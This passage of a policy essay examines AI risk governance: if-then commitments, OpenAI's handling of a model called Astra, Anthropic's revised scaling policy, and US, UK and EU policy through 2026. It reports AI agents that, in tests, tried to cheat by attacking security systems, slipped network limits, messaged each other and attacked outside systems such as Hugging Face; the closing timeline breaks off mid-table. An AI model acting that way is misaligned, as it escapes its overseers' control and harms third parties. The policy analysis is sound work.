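Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. On the usual "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes human extinction or permanent decline in one abrupt event. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

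She borrows her account of the mechanism from systems analysis. An initial disturbance spreads through connected systems, feedback amplifies it, and beyond some threshold the whole network changes abruptly. For example, a government might increase surveillance, meet resistance from citizens, and respond with more surveillance, until democratic institutions collapse. Her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, combines problems that each make the others harder to repair. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and hackers use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids.

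This gives someone who fears catastrophe a reason to care about fraud and disinformation. It also weakens Hinton's distinction between his own fears and Gebru's, which he has called not "existentially serious". Some measures, such as incident reporting, would help with both present harms and catastrophic risks.

But people who put present harms first lose their main advantage, certainty, once they defend work on disinformation as a way to prevent the collapse of civilization. Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she leaves open where the thresholds lie. Societies also repair damage, so harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can recover from them. Kasirzadeh notes that some social harms have no existential implications. A wrongful arrest like Williams's may never contribute to a collapse, and the best reason to prevent such arrests is still the wrong done to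 the person arrested.

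## Rules that tighten when evidence of danger appears

A government that does not know how dangerous AI will become can write strict rules now and apply them only if evidence of danger appears. It specifies in advance which findings would justify stronger rules, gathers evidence, and reviews those rules on a schedule. Risk optimists can accept this because developers carry little extra burden if dangerous capabilities never arrive. People who fear a catastrophe can accept it because officials would not have to negotiate a response from scratch in an emergency.

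### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky set out the best-known version of this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). An if-then commitment is a promise or rule to apply a specified safeguard once a specified capability or danger appears. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that users cannot easily get that help. In a later essay, Karnofsky (2024) added that a developer should delay deployment if the safeguards are not ready. The conditional pause that one of Matthew Barnett's critics proposed in 2023 was an if-then commitment.

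People can support the same commitment while disagreeing about whether the danger is close, or even real, because they only have to agree on what should happen if it comes. Partly for this reason, the idea spread quickly. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks based on it, and sixteen companies had said they would publish similar ones by the 2025 AI summit in France.

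Karnofsky did not expect the first versions to be right. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he recommended that companies adopt such practices early and improve them through use, as they do with their products. This makes sense when nobody has written such rules before, but outsiders have less reason to rely on a promise if the company expects to rewrite it.

### The parts of a working trigger

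A working trigger consists of a measurable capability, a threshold, a test, someone who decides, a consequence and a deadline. In a hypothetical law about biological weapons, the capability could be helping untrained people complete a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as growing a virus. The threshold could be a success rate 15 percentage points higher than that of people who have only a search engine. The test would be a randomized trial using a version of the model that does not refuse requests. A public agency would have 30 days after the trial to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. If it had, the developer could not release the model until its filters reliably blocked such help.

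A trigger for stricter rules is easy to avoid unless it has a threshold set in advance, an independent decision-maker and a deadline. Without a threshold, people will argue about what counts as dangerous after they have seen the result. A developer that makes the decision itself has a financial reason to find that its model is below the threshold. Without a deadline, the argument can continue while the public uses the model. Training computation is easier to measure than what a model can do, but the problems with compute thresholds show that it is a poor substitute for testing the model.

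Legislators also have to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive. Suppose 50 people in the trial use the model and 50 use only a search engine, and 20% of the first group succeed against 10% of the second. The measured rise is 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the true rise could be above or below 15. The developer may release the model if the agency can act only on proof of danger, but not if the developer has to prove that the rise is below 15 points. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 385 people in each group, and the developer might have a stronger model before a trial that large ended.

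One way to force a review is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, for example, puts a three-year limit on audit duties. A sunset clause would ease Barnett's fear that temporary restrictions become permanent by default, though a deadlocked legislature could also let a useful law expire. A regulatory sandbox helps gather evidence. An agency lets a company try out a product on a small scale, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. The British financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and the EU's AI Act calls for member states to set them up for AI. Sandboxes suit products such as diagnostic software, whose mistakes stay within the trial, but are much less suitable for a model that might attack computers outside the trial.

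### How much evidence to demand

Everyone in this debate claims to want policy based on evidence, but they disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In a *Science* article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should help produce evidence as well as use it. The twenty authors include Arvind Narayanan and Fei-Fei Li, who criticized SB 1047. The group wants officials to look for ways to get evidence faster when experts disagree about a type of risk. It favors testing before release, more disclosure by developers, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults in models.

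They also want governments to help scientists reach a consensus. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes the international scientific report on AI safety, which brought together almost 100 experts, as a starting point. A consensus would make regulation much easier to defend. But the article acknowledges how divided AI researchers are, so waiting for them to agree could delay regulation for a very long time.

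Several of the same people advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), they applied this approach to state law. The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) sums up their principle as "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their safety practices, and outsiders could check it. Officials would collect reports of harmful incidents, as they already do for medicines and aircraft, and adjust the thresholds for regulation as the technology changed.

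The California working group counted as evidence both harms that have already happened and the results of simulations and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. It observed that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This standard is much easier to meet than Adam Thierer's, which requires opponents of a technology to show serious harm. But the nuclear comparison makes AI forecasts seem more reliable than they are. Physicists could predict the damage because they had a well-tested theory of nuclear fission, and nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI.

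*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high standard of evidence favors inaction. Familiar, countable harms are easier to study than unfamiliar ones. AI companies also choose what to disclose about their models, and they fund or employ many of the people who study them. There may therefore be little evidence of a risk because few people have been able to look for it. The paper points out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. It warns of the same tactic in AI, where Marc Andreessen's investment firm has published an article titled *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*.

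The tobacco comparison supports only part of this argument. By the mid-1960s, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, so the companies were disputing strong evidence. The evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is far weaker, and people can ask for more in good faith. But tobacco's history shows that an industry can exploit a demand for proof, especially when it controls much of the information.

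Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first make it possible to find and study risks. They list 15 goals, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The *Science* article and the California report recommend many of the same measures, so there is little disagreement about them. The California working group also drew the same lesson from the history of tobacco.

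The remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is coming in. People who require proof of danger think an unstudied risk does not justify restrictions. Casper and colleagues object that this standard rewards companies for not looking for risks. An if-then rule can partly address this problem by barring developers from releasing a model until they have run the required test. However, it cannot guarantee that the evidence will arrive before the harm, which pessimists consider the main weakness of the approach.

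### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its own if-then rules to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create an entirely new kind of threat, so it also needs safeguards during development.

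A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

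On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. If the new monitoring raised an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

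On September 1, OpenAI announced its finding that Astra was Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running the browser. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

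No test score could settle whether the threshold had been met, because it refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number. The examples OpenAI published involve a browser and an operating system. OpenAI could have argued that these were not many, so it deserves some credit for accepting the stricter reading.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI did what its framework required. Training and testing that met the new controls continued in August, so work on Astra never fully stopped. But the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company could avoid a full halt by writing a new standard and judging that some of the work already met it. OpenAI restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, on August 28, four days before it announced the finding. Under the framework, OpenAI should start building safeguards when a model seems likely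 to cross a threshold, and it was right to act early. But as a result, most of the interruption was over before the company formally declared that the model had crossed the threshold.

The framework was also only partly responsible for the interruption. OpenAI says that the two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. Some of the delay was therefore a response to an attack that had already happened, and the test results alone might have led to a shorter delay.

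Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, each model was given very difficult hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the risk was low enough for release, and at first limited the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

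These are large improvements, but Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the forbidden requests, leaving OpenAI's other filters to catch them. The framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it sets no pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, criticizes this wording because it could describe the right standard for any level of danger. The Astra decision supports that criticism, because outsiders can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have stopped the release.

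In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still promising that update when it announced the training pause in August 2026. Although OpenAI had named the dangerous capability well in advance, it worked out much of the response after the capability appeared.

### How Anthropic changed its triggers

Anthropic changed its triggers before its models reached the most demanding ones. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026.

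*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons. It moved many of the stricter ones, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also raised the next threshold for automated AI research from a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic to a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year. In return, Anthropic promised a public report on risk every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

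Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, starting with the ambiguity of its tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but it could not persuade other companies or governments to act on evidence that left its own staff unsure.

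Anthropic also thought one company could not implement some of the future safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that found nobody could currently protect model weights against the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The federal government had also become more interested in competition than in safety. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

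Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the revision, gave a fuller defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, and he opposed pausing while other companies continued. The old policy also gave the people who assessed risk a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could stop the company's work.

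Karnofsky still thinks the earlier triggers did some good. Anthropic's models became harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts this would have happened without the policy, because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Those triggers required safeguards the company could build, but he found that people lost the sense of urgency when the requirements became unrealistic.

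Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, were at first mostly critical of the change. They think that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have damaged its reputation, and pausing to keep it would have strongly signaled that the danger was real. If Anthropic instead published a report acknowledging high risk and defending a release, it would get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and they note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

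However, Williams and Freund came to prefer the new policy, partly because the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. From the start, Anthropic had allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they would rather it admitted this than left in place a promise it did not expect to honor.

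Other critics see a longer pattern. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made a similar complaint in May 2025, nine months before version 3.0. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that current models have met, or nearly met, the triggers people would have written in 2020. One of its examples, a model that shows what looks like deceptive behavior, would be a poor trigger because a trivial lie by a chatbot could set it off. But people do get used to capabilities that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write thresholds down early.

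Karnofsky's point about incentives is convincing, but it does not justify removing the consequence. Somebody else can judge whether a model is dangerous if its developer is reluctant to, and the same rule can apply to rivals if the developer fears losing to them. Both changes require a law, and the executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary testing. Williams and Freund similarly argue that Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation if it believed its own argument about competition. Amodei did call for shared rules that September, and Anthropic's training delay in November shows that dropping the pledge did not rule out stopping.

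Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, reaching version 3.4 by July 8, 2026. In 2024, Karnofsky recommended frequent revision, and some thresholds do turn out to be badly chosen. But a company can describe a retreat as a correction, and the public may not be able to tell the difference. A law could let developers tighten a threshold immediately but require them to publish their reasons and get approval from an outside reviewer before loosening one.

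## How governments moved from safety to opportunity, and partly back

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that imposed a compulsory rule on developers of frontier models. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. During 2025, American, British and European officials adopted much of what risk optimists recommend, though little in their official texts suggests they had come to think a catastrophe was less likely. In 2026, the US government returned to reviewing frontier models, this time asking companies to take part voluntarily.

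### Bletchley and Order 14110

In November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test such models.

Two days before the summit opened, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered much besides catastrophe, including discrimination, workers' rights and privacy. Its rule for developers applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by their potential to evade human control through deception, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or make it much easier for non-experts to build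 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise test, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests, including tests of whether it could copy itself. Owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full theoretical speed, would need about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations, so officials would in principle have known about every data center that could complete a training run of that size faster.

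These provisions gave officials information but no power to stop a training run. They also rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, rather than a new statute, so the next president could cancel them without Congress. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them.

### The American turn

Three days after revoking Biden's Order 14110, Trump signed Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. The new order does not discuss catastrophic risk.

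In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the next major summit, in Paris, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he complains that such conferences are often "too risk averse" and warns that restrictions would unfairly benefit incumbents, much as Marc Andreessen had argued about licensing. He also objected to the cost of European privacy law for small firms and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The line people remembered was that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

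Adamson and Madhani (2025) described a three-way rift at the summit, with Europe regulating AI, China expanding it through state-backed companies, and the United States now opposed to most restraint. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the closing declaration, but for different reasons. The British government complained that the text did too little to address national security, which suggests that it was still worried about AI's risks.

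The July 2025 action plan presented winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the plan also called for removing onerous regulations. But the plan acknowledged that people understand little about how frontier systems work internally. It recommended research on interpretability and control, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and the kind of DNA screening that became federal policy in November 2026. These recommendations and the plan's support for open-weight models come close to the resilience program that Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed three months earlier.

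The administration was more hostile to rules made elsewhere. Order 14365, signed in December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It required the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones (Federal Register, 2025). States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It exempted child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI from the federal law the administration wanted Congress to pass. The order did not name the frontier laws, but it called for a list of laws that might unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. Opponents of the frontier laws could try to apply that description to compulsory safety reports.

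At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted exports of American technology and "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The following month the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarizes as a proposal to override state AI laws without creating any new regulatory body. The framework was only a proposal, but it was the administration's furthest departure from Order 14110.

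### What Europe delayed and what it kept

In the week of the Paris summit, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI to sue. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it did not foresee agreement on the proposal.

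The EU then delayed part of the AI Act, its main AI law. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, were due to begin in August 2026. Days before that date, a new law postponed most of them to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission argued that the rules were too burdensome and pointed out, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

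The delay did not affect the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Companies may show that they comply by following an accompanying code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these binding duties with the American approach.

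### What changed at the safety institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promising that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute stopped working on bias and added a team on crime, but its work was otherwise largely unchanged. It still tests frontier models before release, and in May 2026 it agreed to share findings with its Australian counterpart, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

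The American institute changed more. In June 2025 it became CAISI, and the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The statement did not list evasion of human control, which Order 14110 had included alongside weapons and hacking.

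Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie has the better case on testing. According to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, CAISI had carried out about 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI had also supplied GPT-5.5 before its release. But officials did not say which models they had tested. Carvao is also right that the agency now had a duty to defend the industry abroad as well as examine its products.

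On both sides of the Atlantic, people who put present harms first lost at least as much as people who fear catastrophe. Britain's institute set aside work on bias, Trump's administration attacked an anti-discrimination law, and the EU postponed its rules on hiring and credit while keeping those on the largest models. The governments justified these changes by complaining about burdens on business and, in Washington, about ideology. None cited catastrophic risk, so the changes don't prove that concern about catastrophe crowds out other concerns.

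### Why governments changed course

To a risk optimist, the simplest explanation for the shift would be that officials came to think the risk was lower, but this explanation has the least support. Trump's 2025 orders on AI dominance and on state laws contain no estimate of the risk and no claim that it has fallen. The word "demonstrable" in CAISI's instructions comes closest to such a claim, but it sets a standard of evidence, much like the one Adam Thierer defends. AI Impacts' surveys suggest that researchers had not become less worried either, although the latest results were unpublished when governments made these decisions. Officials may still have thought privately that the danger was small. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. If he already believed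 this in January 2025, it would help explain the revocation, but the official texts cannot show whether he did.

Rivalry with China has much better support in the American documents as an explanation for the change. Order 14365 says the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". But the rivalry already existed under Biden, whose government had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022 and still wrote Order 14110. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked that order, too late to have caused a repeal that the Republican platform had promised six months earlier. The release did impress people elsewhere. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* cites DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly innovation can arrive.

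The administration also didn't always act as if the country were in a race. In December 2025, the month of Order 14365, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by the following May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Still, it is odd to reject safety rules because they might make the country lose its lead, and then sell its rival the chips it needs to catch up.

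Officials in Britain, the EU and the United States all hoped for economic growth. In the announcement about its institute, Britain promised growth that would "put more money in people's pockets" and described a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In his 2024 report on EU competitiveness, Mario Draghi had blamed regulation for holding back European technology companies. The hope of growth also explains why Britain and the EU moved in the same direction as the United States when neither had much prospect of winning a race. Governments wanted growth in 2023 too, and Order 14110 has a section of principles on innovation and competition, but officials' view of how much safety rules would reduce growth seems to have changed since then.

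The influence of lobbying is harder to judge, because an executive order does not record who asked for it. The best evidence comes from later decisions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the chip sales, and industry objections shaped the order of June 2026. These cases show that companies could change or delay a policy, but not that they caused the turn in January 2025.

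The American turn also owes a lot to the 2024 election. The Republican platform said Biden's order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Order 14179 opens by saying AI must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Some of the rules on frontier models may have been dropped only because they were in the same order as rules on equity. A change of government cannot explain the European Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act, though, because Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both then and when it proposed the Act.

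The official record therefore fits a change in how governments judged the drawbacks of regulation better than a change in how they judged the danger of AI, so it is weak evidence for optimism about the risk. It also means that a government could return to prioritizing safety without revising its overall estimate of the risk much, once some particular danger looked serious enough.

### The order of June 2026

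Concern about hacking drew the US government partly back toward safety. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Mythos only to selected partners, so that they could repair their software before others had a similar tool. The White House then drafted an order on reviewing such models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited leading AI executives to the signing. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand on May 21, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

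Trump signed a revised version, Order 14409, on June 2. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared it with the draft and found few differences. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. The signed order allows 30, though some in the industry had pressed for 14. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document.

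Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may get the model later than these partners do. The order states that nothing in its section on this process authorizes compulsory licensing or preclearance.

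It is narrower than Biden's order in another respect, because only hacking ability can trigger a review. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not trigger one. Levi and colleagues see some continuity with the voluntary testing promises Biden obtained from companies in 2023. They add that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner, so participation is not entirely voluntary.

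The rest of the order is meant to build resilience. It sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and distribute repairs, and directs officials to make defensive tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But it provides no new money for this, and directs the budget office only to find out whether existing grants could support AI tools that detect flaws.

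Officials finished the detailed framework for reviews by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. On September 9, a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups asked Trump to do so. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity and Thierer's R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Secrecy also weakens the framework as a trigger, since outsiders can't check whether officials applied the threshold or changed it.

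### The accord and its deadlines

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other companies' systems, and calls for regulation grew. Trump responded on September 29 by signing a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

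Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) treats this "self-policing" as a step back from the June order. That is fair on enforcement, because the accord gives the government no part in checking models. But the accord covers more dangers than the order did. It calls on companies to monitor their models' alignment and make sure the models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. This brings back part of the concern about human control that had disappeared in 2025.

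| Official text | Compulsory for developers? | Dangers it names |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023) | Yes, reporting only | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; evasion of human control |
| CAISI's instructions (2025) | No | Hacking; biological and chemical threats; covert behavior in adversaries' AI |
| Order 14409 (2026) | No | Hacking |
| White House accord (2026) | No | Hacking; biological and chemical threats; misalignment and unintended access to systems |

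An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The order imposes no duties on developers. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance again praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

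On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, and noted that Trump's post set no timeline. Crowell & Moring cite reports that the group will deliver a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027. Clayton, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to how financial regulators worked out risk models with banks, though those regulators could penalize a bank that ignored them and this scheme is voluntary.

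The accord had no dates until December 3, when officials met the companies again. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the order is awkward because the auditors are due a month before the standards. Each company chooses its own auditor. An auditor hired in December could help write better standards, but it could also end up measuring the company against whatever standards the company later adopts.

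By then the accord's critics, the Democrats, had won both houses of Congress in the November election, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined two subjects, and many communities oppose data centers because of electricity prices, so the result is weak evidence of how much voters feared catastrophe.

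Without 60 votes in the Senate or Trump's signature, the new majorities will find it easier to investigate than to pass laws. Incoming committee chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies and chip exports, and they could demand to see the framework for reviewing models. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, though some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

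## Whether failures give warning in time

Much of the disagreement between risk optimists and pessimists is about whether small AI failures will come early enough for people to respond before a catastrophic one. Iterative deployment and if-then rules depend on such warnings. Resilience depends on them less, since a hospital can improve its defenses before anyone attacks it. But governments rarely pay for defenses until something has gone wrong.

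### What has to go right

For a warning to prevent a catastrophe, a smaller failure of a similar kind has to come first. People then have to notice it, understand what caused it, and fix the cause before a more capable system fails more seriously. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is about 66% (0.9^4).

Optimists can answer that there will be many small failures. If people have a 90% chance of completing each of three steps (noticing a failure, understanding it and fixing it), they have about a 73% chance of dealing with any one failure. If three failures occur and these chances are independent, the chance that people deal with at least one is about 98%. But the chances are not independent if the same team misses every failure for the same reason, such as a belief that odd behavior during a test is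 harmless.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent should have worked alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates:

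| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8–26 | During training, agents look for ways around their network limits, start leaving one another messages, and reach the internet |
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| June 27 | A security monitor raises an alert; staff trace it to the agents' test but let the test continue |
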